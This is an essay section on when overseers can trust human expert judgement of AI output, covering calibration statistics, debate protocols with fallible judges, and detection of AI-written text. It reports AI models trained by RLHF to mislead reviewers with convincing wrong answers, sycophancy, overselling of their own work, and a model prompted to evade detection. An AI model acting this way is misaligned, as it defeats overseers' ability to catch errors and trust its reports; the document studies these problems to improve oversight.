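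It takes a long record to show that someone has modest skill. By the standard used earlier to estimate how many cases it takes to learn a cue, telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one takes about 194 scored yes-or-no cases. A 70 per cent success rate takes about 47 cases, and a 55 per cent rate about 780. The comparison with 50 per cent is right only if guessing would be right half the time. If 60 per cent of the events happen, someone who always says yes will be right 60 per cent of the time without any skill.

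Serious overconfidence shows up much sooner. Suppose we take 20 events to which an expert gave a 90 per cent chance, and classify the expert as overconfident if 15 or fewer happen. We would correctly classify the overconfident expert about 95 per cent of the time, and wrongly classify a well-calibrated person as overconfident about 4 per cent of the time. An organisation with too few cases to prove its experts are skilled may still be able to identify those whose confidence it shouldn't trust.

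Another test is whether the same people do well repeatedly. Kahneman once obtained eight years of results for about 25 advisers at a firm that managed money for wealthy clients. If some advisers were more skilled than others, those who ranked high in one year should have tended to rank high in other years. He correlated the rankings for all 28 pairs of years, and the average correlation was 0.01. With that many pairs, the average has a random error of only about 0.04, so even a modest difference in skill would probably have shown up. The firm had been using these results to set bonuses. The test shows only that the advisers didn't differ in skill, since the rankings of equally good advisers would also change at random. But it gives clients no reason to pick an adviser for having had a good year.

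### Repeated cases

Experts' judgments often can't be scored against a known correct answer, as when a judge sentences a burglar or a teacher grades an essay. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure for such cases in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that any expert must discriminate between different cases and treat similar cases consistently. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides discrimination by inconsistency.

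To calculate the index, an organisation gives an expert several cases and later gives them again. Suppose Anna and Ben each score four AI-written reports out of 10, on two occasions:

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 6 | 9, 8 | 8.67 | 0.50 | 17.3 |
| Ben | 3, 6 | 6, 4 | 5, 8 | 7, 9 | 5.00 | 3.25 | 1.5 |

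Inconsistency is the variance between a person's two scores for the same report, averaged over the four reports. Discrimination is the variance of the four reports' average scores, multiplied by two because each report has two scores. Someone who scored at random would typically get an index around 1, so Ben's scores are hard to tell from guesses.

If Ben is this inconsistent, he can't be very accurate. If an expert's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.5, and the random errors on the two occasions are independent, neither set of scores can correlate with the truth at more than √0.5, or 0.71. If the scores correlate at 0.25, the limit is 0.5. But consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. Anna would get the same index if her scores depended only on the length of the reports.

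Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a high index is necessary for good performance but doesn't guarantee it, since an expert who consistently responds to something irrelevant can score well. To see how much this matters, they tried the index on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did sums in their heads, and 12 experienced golfers putted at a target from different distances. People who ranked higher on the index also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.46 for the sums and 0.68 for the putting. The golf result is impressive because the calculation used only how far each ball travelled, not where the target was.

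But both groups understood the target they were trying to hit, so they were unlikely to aim consistently at the wrong thing. The index did less well on a more difficult professional judgement. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in descriptions of flying weather. The three groups' scores on the index didn't differ significantly, and pilots with more flying experience didn't score higher. Either the index failed to detect the pilots' expertise in judging weather risk or flying hadn't given them much of it, and the index alone can't show which.

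When a case is repeated, an expert who remembers the first score can give it again, which makes the index too high. And as Weiss and colleagues point out, some tasks can only be done meaningfully once.

### Agreement between experts

Organisations commonly check experts against each other. The simplest way is to ask their colleagues, as researchers in Klein's tradition usually do, but colleagues' opinions may add little to what experts believe about themselves. *Expert Status and Performance* describes workshops in which people's ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them.

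Agreement on actual cases is better evidence. Weiss and colleagues also measured how close each person's answers were to the group's average. This ranked people by accuracy even better than the CWS index did, with correlations of 0.70 for the sums and 0.89 for the putting. They conclude that the average answer can stand in for the correct one when people do the task reasonably well. But someone checking an expert usually wants to find out whether people do the task reasonably well, and experts can agree because they make the same mistake.

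Suppose two reviewers score a set of reports. For each reviewer, 20 per cent of the variance in scores comes from the reports' quality, 60 per cent from how polished the writing is, and 20 per cent from the reviewer's own random errors. If polish is unrelated to quality, the two reviewers' scores will correlate at 0.8 with each other but at only √0.2, or about 0.45, with quality. If the reviewers ignored polish and that 60 per cent came from quality too, their scores would still correlate at 0.8 with each other, but at √0.8, or about 0.89, with quality. Someone who had only the scores could not tell which case applied.

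In the METR study, for example, economists and machine learning experts had different training, but on average they predicted almost the same time saving, 39 and 38 per cent. The work actually took longer, so anyone who took the second group's forecast as confirmation of the first would have become more confident in a wrong prediction. Kahneman and his fellow assessor had even less reason to be reassured by agreement, because they watched the same hour of behaviour and discussed each candidate before grading him.

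### Expert agreement about AI-written news

This problem matters for any attempt to use experts' judgement as the standard for AI systems. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) set out to turn expert judgement into automated evaluation, beginning with AI systems' answers to questions about the news. They cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions and argue that important tasks in medicine, intelligence analysis, law, finance and the evaluation of sensitive content may meet them. But Shanteau's review put intelligence analysts and court judges among the professions that perform poorly, so each task would need checking. It is also unclear what feedback could teach someone to judge neutrality. A journalist may soon learn that a source was wrong, but it is hard to think of an event that would show that a "neutral" verdict was wrong.

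Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed senior experts about specific AI answers, using a method adapted from the cognitive task analysis used to uncover the neonatal nurses' cues. They turned the interviews into written standards. Two other experts applied the standards separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then built an AI judge to reproduce the resulting labels and tested it on cases they had set aside.

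The researchers measured the two experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is how much they disagreed and D_e is how much they would have disagreed by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half of the answers are neutral, two people labelling at random would disagree on half of all answers, so an alpha of 0.72 would mean the experts disagreed on about 14 per cent. The correction for chance matters most for rare labels. Few outlets in the test set were state-controlled, so experts who nearly always said "no" would agree most of the time without any skill.

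The F1 score, which is also at most 1, measures the AI judge's performance. It combines the share of the judge's labels that match the experts' with the share of the experts' labels that the judge reproduces.

| Question | Agreement between experts (alpha, 95% interval) | AI judge against experts' final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 |
| Is the outlet state-controlled? | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 |
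| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 |
| Which way does it lean politically? | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 |

The team had aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67. The alpha for political lean fell just short, and only the interval for source type lies entirely above the target.

These figures are good evidence that trained people can apply most of the standards in much the same way. But the experts were following written rules, so their agreement partly measures how clear the rules are. Two people told to mark every website with a blue logo as unreliable would agree almost perfectly. Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a source is a scholarly journal or a think tank. Even then, it doesn't show that the sources the panel rates highly are more often correct.

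It isn't obvious what accuracy would mean for neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definition of neutrality is the only one or the best one, and they leave open whether an equally qualified panel would have produced different labels. They write, "Expert consensus is not the same as objective truth." The third part of their standards, the factual accuracy of the answers, has the clearest right and wrong answers, but they have not yet reported a validation of it.

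They also compared their AI judge with two AI coding agents that had to invent their own ratings of source quality without seeing any expert labels. The judge's agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was 0.79, on a scale where chance is 0, while the two agents scored 0.03 and 0.30. The experts' standards therefore contain something the agents didn't work out for themselves. But the experts also decided what counted as a bad source, so the comparison can't show that the judge was better at finding unreliable sources. Goldberg's formulas had the same limitation, since they kept any weight the clinician had wrong.

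Testing the accuracy of the source ratings would require comparing them with something other than experts' opinions. For example, someone could take claims from sources that the judge rated high and low, and later check which claims turned out to be true. If 5 per cent of claims from the high-rated sources and 10 per cent from the low-rated ones were false, detecting the difference would take about 435 claims from each group.

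## Which judgements could an overseer accept without breaking them down?

Scoring a judge against known answers takes dozens or hundreds of cases, so overseers can't do it for every question at the bottom of a decomposition. If they knew in advance which kinds of question people answer well without breaking them down, they could stop splitting when they reached one.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024 the AI researcher Jan Leike proposed placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI adopt his distinction in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts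 may disagree about how well someone has done it.

Bowkis and colleagues also count identifying objects in images as fuzzy, because although nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, it is hard to say exactly what makes the answer right. They divide fuzzy tasks by how well people judge the results. On easy-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, such as the bus photograph or ordinary writing, people judge well without being able to state their criteria, but their judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise ones, which include many research tasks. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

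An overseer could accept people's answers without breaking them down when a task is easy to supervise. But the definition of an easy-to-supervise task doesn't help anyone recognise one, because it depends on whether people's judgement is flawed, which is what the overseer wants to know. A task can also be easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for everyone else.

A task without stated criteria can still provide feedback. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) gives the example of writing a good document about company culture. The document is hard to grade by reading it, but its effects may eventually show up in profits. Someone who wrote many such documents and saw the results might learn to judge them. Griffin suggests that some tasks may be fuzzy partly because outcome feedback on them can't be collected safely.

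Crisp tasks can contain fuzzy ones, too. In automated red teaming, one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. Someone has to choose which behaviours to test for and decide whether a particular response counts as a failure before the failures can be counted.

### The human judge as an oracle

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human judge as an oracle, which in computer science is a black box that answers a question in one step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) does the same, and the program that consults the oracle is a plan written in ordinary language. Each leaf judgement is one question to the oracle.

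Irving writes the judge as

H: X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. The judge gives a distribution because people don't always answer the same question in the same way. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" and people say "yes" 70 per cent of the time. The majority of 21 independent answers will then be right about 97 per cent of the time. If people say "yes" only 30 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 97 per cent of the time. Asking more people removes the random error in H and leaves the systematic error.

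The model also includes a procedure M that would reach a safe answer if someone carried it out in full, but that would take too much work. Suppose M splits a question into ten parts and splits each part into ten again, for six levels in all. It would end in a million leaf judgements, which at a minute each would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Debate is a way to skip most of them. One AI system, Alice, defends an answer, and another, Bob, attacks it. At each level Bob picks the part he disputes, and they continue with that part alone. In the ideal case, a person judges only the one leaf that Alice and Bob end up disputing.

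The main attraction of debate is that it reduces how much an overseer has to judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol that extends oversight to computations the verifier could not feasibly perform. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of a debate's transcript a judge must inspect, and concludes that oversight of complex tasks may need very few human judgements. But with fewer judgements, each one matters more. Random errors partly cancel when an overseer adds up twenty scores, but a debate that comes down to one leaf, a claim the judge decides directly, goes wrong if the judge gets that claim wrong.

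Irving therefore starts from a weaker assumption than a perfect judge. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. He then gives Bob an extra power. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions, subject to

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

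This helps because Bob can use the power to correct people's mistakes. Suppose Alice defends a false statement with an argument that works only because people get certain leaf questions wrong. If the assumption holds, the questions people get wrong make up at most ε of μ, so Bob can mark exactly those and put in the right answers, and Alice's argument fails. Irving's guarantee is that, between debaters with unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on an ε-fraction of questions.

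But Bob can also overwrite correct answers. Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can mark 100 of them. If Alice's case depends on judgements about 40 studies, Bob can reverse all 40 and win even though she is right. If she has 300 studies and needs only a majority of them to hold up, he can reverse 100 and she still wins. A win for Alice is therefore good evidence for her statement, but Bob may win only because her evidence was too narrow.

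Bob also has to fix his choice of questions before the debate, and a list covering every possible question would be impossibly long. Irving suggests saving a copy of the AI system that plays Bob once it has seen the question in dispute. Whenever the debate reaches a leaf, a fresh version of this copy decides whether Bob rejects the judge's answer. Running the copy on questions drawn from μ shows whether it rejects too many. But Bob may have to work out a great deal before the copy is saved, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

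### Ordinary questions and the questions a debate asks

The main weakness of this approach is that μ could mean either the distribution of questions people ordinarily answer or the distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters produce. Irving stresses that these may be very different.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 1 per cent of ordinary questions, but 30 per cent of the leaf questions in a debate come from that 1 per cent, so the judge is wrong on 30 per cent of the leaves. If a conclusion depends on the judge being right on all of five leaves, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error rises from about 5 per cent to 83 per cent. The judge is still as accurate on ordinary questions as before and may notice nothing unusual.

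More generally, if no question comes up in a debate more than *k* times as often as it ordinarily does, the judge errs on at most *k*ε of the leaves. In this example *k* is at least 30. To be sure that the judge errs on no more than 5 per cent of the leaves, an overseer would have to show that *k* was at most 5, which would require knowing how often each kind of question ordinarily comes up.

Bob's extra power doesn't fully solve this. If μ is the distribution of ordinary questions, Bob can mark the troublesome 1 per cent and correct the judge wherever the debate goes. But nearly all the questions in a debate about a specialised subject may fall within some other 1 per cent of ordinary questions. Bob can then overwrite nearly every answer, so Alice can't establish anything. If μ is the distribution of questions that debates produce, developers can at least sample it by running the trained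 debaters and recording the leaves. But the judge is wrong on 30 per cent of those questions, so ε can't be 1 per cent. Irving acknowledges that the limit on errors remains an assumption with either distribution.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that experiments can't verify ε when there are no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers with more resources, such as a larger team with more expertise and more time. If such a team checked 300 random answers and found no errors, one could be about 95 per cent confident that ε was below 1 per cent. But this works only if the team catches the judge's errors, and a team that shares the judge's biases won't catch the systematic ones.

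Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work people want from it, then lower ε a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". The method would show how much error the system could tolerate while remaining useful, but not how often people are wrong.

Dai also offered an analogy with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. Suppose Alice claims that a particular program stops. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer, and Alice wins only if she could have proved her claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it. The worry seems serious for research, where a conclusion often depends on a few specialised judgements, as with Alice's 40 studies.

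Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of human error, because a single ε doesn't capture how errors vary. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or out of their depth, and these mistakes may be mostly random, but a manipulator can cause people to err in a chosen direction.

Earlier formal analyses of debate mostly avoided the problem because, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), they treat human judgements as correct by definition. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a newer protocol and proves that it is optimal, in a technical sense, unless one assumes more about the structure of human judgements. Further progress may therefore depend on finding out which questions people answer well, and the psychology of expertise can help with that.

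### A test for accepting a judgement whole

Neither Irving nor Bowkis and colleagues give a rule for when to stop splitting a question. The following test is an inference from their work and from the research on expert intuition, and it needs testing itself. An overseer could accept someone's judgement whole if all of these hold:

- **Valid cues.** The case offers cues that go with the right answer. The evidence might be a causal explanation, or a person or formula that consistently beats chance.
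- **Feedback.** The person has learned from many cases of this very kind and found out the right answers.
- **A scored record.** Someone has compared the person's judgements with known answers, and the error rate is low enough for the purpose.
- **Similar cases.** The new case is like the ones the person learned from and the ones in the record.

A good record on a large random sample of the cases at issue would be enough by itself, since nobody can keep beating chance without valid cues. But most records are short, and the other conditions help an overseer decide how much to trust them. Suppose someone gets 15 out of 20 yes-or-no questions right. A skilled judge who is right 80 per cent of the time is about 12 times as likely to get this score as someone who guesses. If the task has valid cues and good feedback, and the judge therefore had a 50 per cent chance of being skilled before the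 test, the score raises that chance to 92 per cent. If the task has neither, and the chance was only 5 per cent, the same score raises it to 38 per cent.

Requiring similar cases is meant to address the problem with μ. An error rate describes the questions it was measured on, so an overseer who applies it to different questions is guessing. The cases have to be similar in whatever makes the cues work, which can be hard to judge.

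### Recognising AI-written text

People who often use AI for writing seem to be very good at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They took 150 non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines and had AI models write a counterpart to each, with the same title and subtitle. Nine freelancers judged some or all of the articles one at a time, in random order, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 and explaining each answer.

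Four of the freelancers never used AI models, or never used them for writing. On the first 60 articles, they identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI-written, so they did little better than chance. The other five often used AI models for writing. They identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3 per cent of the human ones. The groups' confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.03 for the first group and 4.39 for the second.

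The frequent users went on to judge four more batches of 60. Their majority vote was right on 299 of the 300 articles, and it never labelled a human article as AI-written. One person's results show how fragile an individual's skill can be:

| Writer of the AI articles | Identified by majority vote | Identified by Annotator 3 | Identified by each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 87% | 90–97% |
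| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 80–100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 93% | 87–100% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 17% | 90–100% |
| o1-Pro, told how to avoid detection | 100% | 0% | 87–100% |

Annotator 3's accuracy collapsed because they took informal language, such as contractions and slang, as a sign of a human writer, and the new model, o1-Pro, used a lot of it. They had been nearly perfect on 120 articles by earlier models and their human counterparts, so no one could have predicted the collapse from their record. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other annotators relied on different cues. One noticed that the models kept using the same names for people, and another looked for quotations that sounded unnatural. For the last batch, the detection rates of the other four imply that a majority would catch about 97 per cent of the AI articles even with Annotator 3 missing everything,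 if the others' errors were independent.

The frequent users may have met the feedback condition through their own use of ChatGPT, although Russell and colleagues never told them which answers were wrong. A person who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows who wrote it, so these users had probably seen thousands of passages whose origin they knew, and could learn from them without guessing who wrote them. The study doesn't test how they learned, but if this is right, people can meet the feedback condition by studying cases with known answers as well as by finding out whether their own judgements were right.

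By this test, an overseer in early 2025 could have accepted the panel's verdict on a magazine-style article written by one of these models. Relying on a single member would have been riskier, partly because of Annotator 3 and partly because AI-written articles may be rarer than in the study, where they made up half the total. If only 50 out of 1,000 articles were AI-written, someone with the group's average rates on the first batch would correctly flag about 46 of the 50, but would also flag about 31 of the 950 human articles. About two in five of their accusations would be false, even though their skill is the same as in the study.

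The panel's record is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and no retest of frequent users on newer models appears to have been published. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news text, including text from six families of models, and found that participants couldn't tell the machine-written text from the human. But it didn't test frequent users as a group, and the freelancers who didn't write with AI had already done almost as badly in 2025. The frequent users may have kept up with the new models, or they may all have fallen behind, as Annotator 3 did.

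An overseer could find out fairly cheaply. Whoever generates the test articles knows the answers, so this task is easier to rescore than most fuzzy tasks. At the rates Russell and colleagues paid, having five people judge 60 new articles would cost about $865.

### A maintainer's sense that a change is risky

The maintainer of a software project decides which changes to accept. An experienced maintainer may feel that a proposed change will cause trouble before finding anything wrong with it. There are good causal reasons to expect valid cues here. For instance, a change to code that many other parts depend on can break more than a change to a help page can.

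The maintainer also gets feedback, because accepted changes that break something often do so within days or weeks. The maintainer learns less from rejected changes, since nobody runs them. Some risks, such as a design that makes every later change harder, take years to appear, and a maintainer's intuition about these deserves less trust.

Maintainers rarely have a scored record of their judgements, but they could build one by rating the risk of each change before accepting it. Suppose a maintainer accepts 300 changes in a year and rates 60 of them as risky. If 15 of the risky changes later cause a fault, and so do 15 of the other 240, the fault rates are 25 per cent and about 6 per cent. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The maintainer's skill may be even greater than this, because extra testing of the risky changes will have prevented some faults.

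But half of the faults came from changes that the maintainer thought were fine. Given this record, an overseer could reasonably order extra tests whenever the maintainer warns about a change, without asking for reasons. The overseer would need more than the maintainer's approval, though, if faults in 6 per cent of approved changes were too many.

*benchmarking real work* suggests asking maintainers whether they would accept AI-written changes, and calls this kind of human grading one gold standard for fuzzy tasks. This is a sensible way to find out whether AI systems meet maintainers' standards, but it doesn't show how well those standards predict faults. That would require checking the maintainers' judgements against what happens to the code afterwards.

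An overseer of AI-written code may also lack the maintainer's advantages. AISI points out that people who audit AI systems' work on AI research may often be unfamiliar with the code. They may also see a long run of changes that are nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for a bad one. Even a maintainer's record of judging colleagues' code on one project is weak evidence of how well they would judge someone else's project or AI-written code, partly because tidiness may not be a sign of care when an AI system writes the code. The maintainer should at least keep a separate record for AI-written changes, and shouldn't rely on the AI system's own description of its work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current systems often oversell their work, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

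### A reader's sense that an argument is sound

A reader's sense that an argument is sound does worst of the three judgements on the test, though overseers may need it most often. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Readers form impressions of soundness all the time but seldom find out whether they were right.

Learning that an argument's conclusion was true doesn't help much in judging whether the argument was sound, because bad arguments can have true conclusions. Suppose half of the arguments someone reads are sound, and the unsound ones reach a true conclusion half of the time. Learning that a conclusion is true then raises the chance that its argument was sound only from 50 to 67 per cent. A false conclusion proves that something was wrong with the argument, but doesn't show which step. So readers' taste in arguments can go largely uncorrected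 for years.

AISI describes early studies at OpenAI in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language, or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Judges may do better when someone can object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites several experiments in which judges were more accurate with two debaters on opposite sides than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser was a person, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

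AISI notes that people can judge whether human experts are trustworthy from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, even without knowing the subject. It leaves open whether AI models give similar signals. Someone who learned to judge arguments from human experts therefore can't assume that the same sense works on arguments written by AI.

Specialists may pass the test in a narrow area. A mathematician who has refereed proofs in one field for decades, and has later learned which ones had gaps, could reliably sense when a proof is wrong. But a reader who judges by feel can be fooled even on a task with clear right answers. Bowkis and colleagues mention AI-written proofs that are compelling but false. The overseer should keep splitting most arguments until someone can look up or calculate each part, or a person with a suitable record can judge it.

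### When splitting makes the answer worse

If someone's judgement passes the test, splitting the question into parts can do harm. The expert has practised on whole cases, so their record doesn't show how well they judge the parts. A neonatal nurse may know at a glance that an infant is getting ill, but not know whether a slight change of colour is worrying on its own. Asking about each sign separately would remove the combinations that Militello's nurses had learned to recognise.

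The study of AI-written text gives some evidence that experts know more than they can list. Russell and colleagues paid their five frequent users to write down the clues they looked for, and organised these into a guidebook. They then gave o1-Pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that would evade a detector using those clues. The experts' majority vote still caught all 30 of these articles. GPT-4o, given the same guidebook and asked who wrote each article, caught 80 per cent of the ordinary o1-Pro articles but only 3 per cent of the evasive ones. This isn't a clean test of decomposition, because a model rather than the experts applied the list, and it wasn't asked about each clue separately. But it does show that the experts could still identify AI-written articles when the model writing them had been told to avoid the clues they had listed.

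Splitting a judgement into parts can also multiply errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition remains useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but easier parts can still produce a worse answer. Suppose an expert misjudges 10 per cent of whole cases, and an overseer splits each case into five questions that must all be answered correctly. If the expert gets each question wrong only 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the combined answer is wrong about 23 per cent of the time. The error rate on each question has to fall below about 2 per cent before splitting improves on the original judgement. Errors accumulate less when the parts are separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, because one mistake then needn't make the answer wrong.

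There is still a strong case for breaking judgements down. On many of the questions overseers most need to answer, nobody has a track record, so overseers lose little by giving up an overall judgement. Breaking down a vague question can also turn part of it into precise questions. For example, a maintainer who feels uneasy about a change might ask whether the program still works when it receives an empty file, which a computer can check in seconds.

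People can also be much better at judging the parts than at combining them, as the pathologists in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease were. An overseer who accepted their overall ratings would have lost the useful information in their judgements of the parts. The nurses and the pathologists were both experienced professionals looking for signs of disease, so experience alone doesn't show whether splitting a judgement will help. To find out, someone has to score both methods on the same cases.

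An overseer who can't yet accept a judgement without breaking it down could ask for specific answers first and then an overall judgement, as Kahneman did in his army interview. For example, a maintainer could answer specific questions about a code change and then say how risky it feels. If every specific answer is reassuring but the change still feels wrong, the questions may have missed something.

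## Does the intuition still hold when an AI has been trained to win approval?

An engineer's distrust of untidy code is little help against an AI system that writes tidy code whether or not the code works. Other signs of care, such as fluent writing, detail and references, can lose their value in the same way. Suppose half of all reports by people are sound, and that 80 per cent of the sound reports and 30 per cent of the unsound ones are polished. Then 73 per cent of the polished reports are sound. But if an AI system polishes 98 per cent of its reports, whether or not they are sound, its polished reports are no more likely to be sound than its reports in general.

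In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train an AI on human approval, developers train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters judge soundness partly by polish, which is a form of attribute substitution, the system can raise its score by adding polish as well as by being right. Adding polish is often easier, so this training tends to produce systems whose outputs seem sounder than they are.

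People do judge AI output by such features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically how training affects one such feature, agreement with what the user already believes. To a first approximation, the change in how often the system agrees is proportional to the covariance, measured before training, between agreement and the learned reward. If a share *p* of answers agree, and they score Δ higher on average than the others, that covariance is *p*(1 − *p*)Δ. Training therefore increases agreement whenever Δ is positive, whether or not the user is right, and raters don't need to prefer agreement strongly for this to happen. The same reasoning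 should apply to polish, length or anything else that raters reward.

### What happens to a reviewer's catch rate

Training can also change which errors are left for a reviewer to find. Suppose a system produces 100 wrong outputs. Eighty are of an obvious kind, which the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the time, and 20 are of a subtle kind, which the reviewer catches 10 per cent of the time. The reviewer catches 72 + 2, or 74. If training removes exactly those errors, 26 remain, and the same reviewer catches only about 9 of them:

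| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Share the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 74% |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 26 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 | 14% |

The reviewer is as good as before at catching each kind of error, but the mix of errors has changed. An overseer who didn't know this would take the 9 errors the reviewer found, apply its past catch rate of 74 per cent, and conclude that there were about 12 errors in total, with 3 missed. The reviewer actually missed 17. Any error rate measured before training has the same weakness, including the one assumed for the judge in Irving's model of debate.

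Still, the training in this example helped. It replaced every error the reviewer caught with a correct output, which reduced the errors from 100 to 26 and the number the reviewer missed from 26 to 17. But if a system can't find the right answer, training can only replace errors that reviewers catch with errors that they miss. If all 100 outputs were still wrong after training, with obvious and subtle errors in the ratio of 8 to 18, the reviewer would catch 35 and miss 65. Whether training on approval helps or harms therefore depends heavily on whether the system can raise its score by giving correct answers.

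### Models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real reviewers. They used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check whether the work reviewers approved was correct.

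The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question, and the other had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. In a pilot study, people reviewing programs mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. This reward correlated with reviewers' judgements at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between reviewers.

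Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know which outputs came from before the training and which from after. Correctness barely rose, but approval did:

| | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
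|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. They put in at least as much effort after the AI's training as before. They still used their full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71 and 90 per cent of individual reviewers got worse, depending on the setting.

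The reviewers' explanations indicate which cues had failed. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted reviewers. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests. They were also less likely to contain the common mistakes that reviewers looked for first. The later programs were harder to read, which might have been a warning, but reviewers responded by relying more on their own tests.

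Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that faults in the training produced much of this result. The code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. They retrained a system in the setting with the general reward, using a newer model and the full stories, and its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

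Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long inputs is common. They had kept the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real reviewers don't have time to check long articles. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper didn't mention this. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the study provides little evidence of how often ordinary training does so. They are less critical of the programming result, and would be somewhat surprised if most of the effect came from the code cutting off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions.

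Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, so they haven't overturned the finding that reviewers approved more wrong outputs. But they have undermined the claim that normal training led to those outputs. The question-answering model couldn't have learned to be right about most of the stories, so it was like the system whose 100 outputs all stay wrong. The study is therefore a poor guide to tasks where a system can find the answer and raters can recognise it. It may be a better guide to hard research questions, where both may be impossible.

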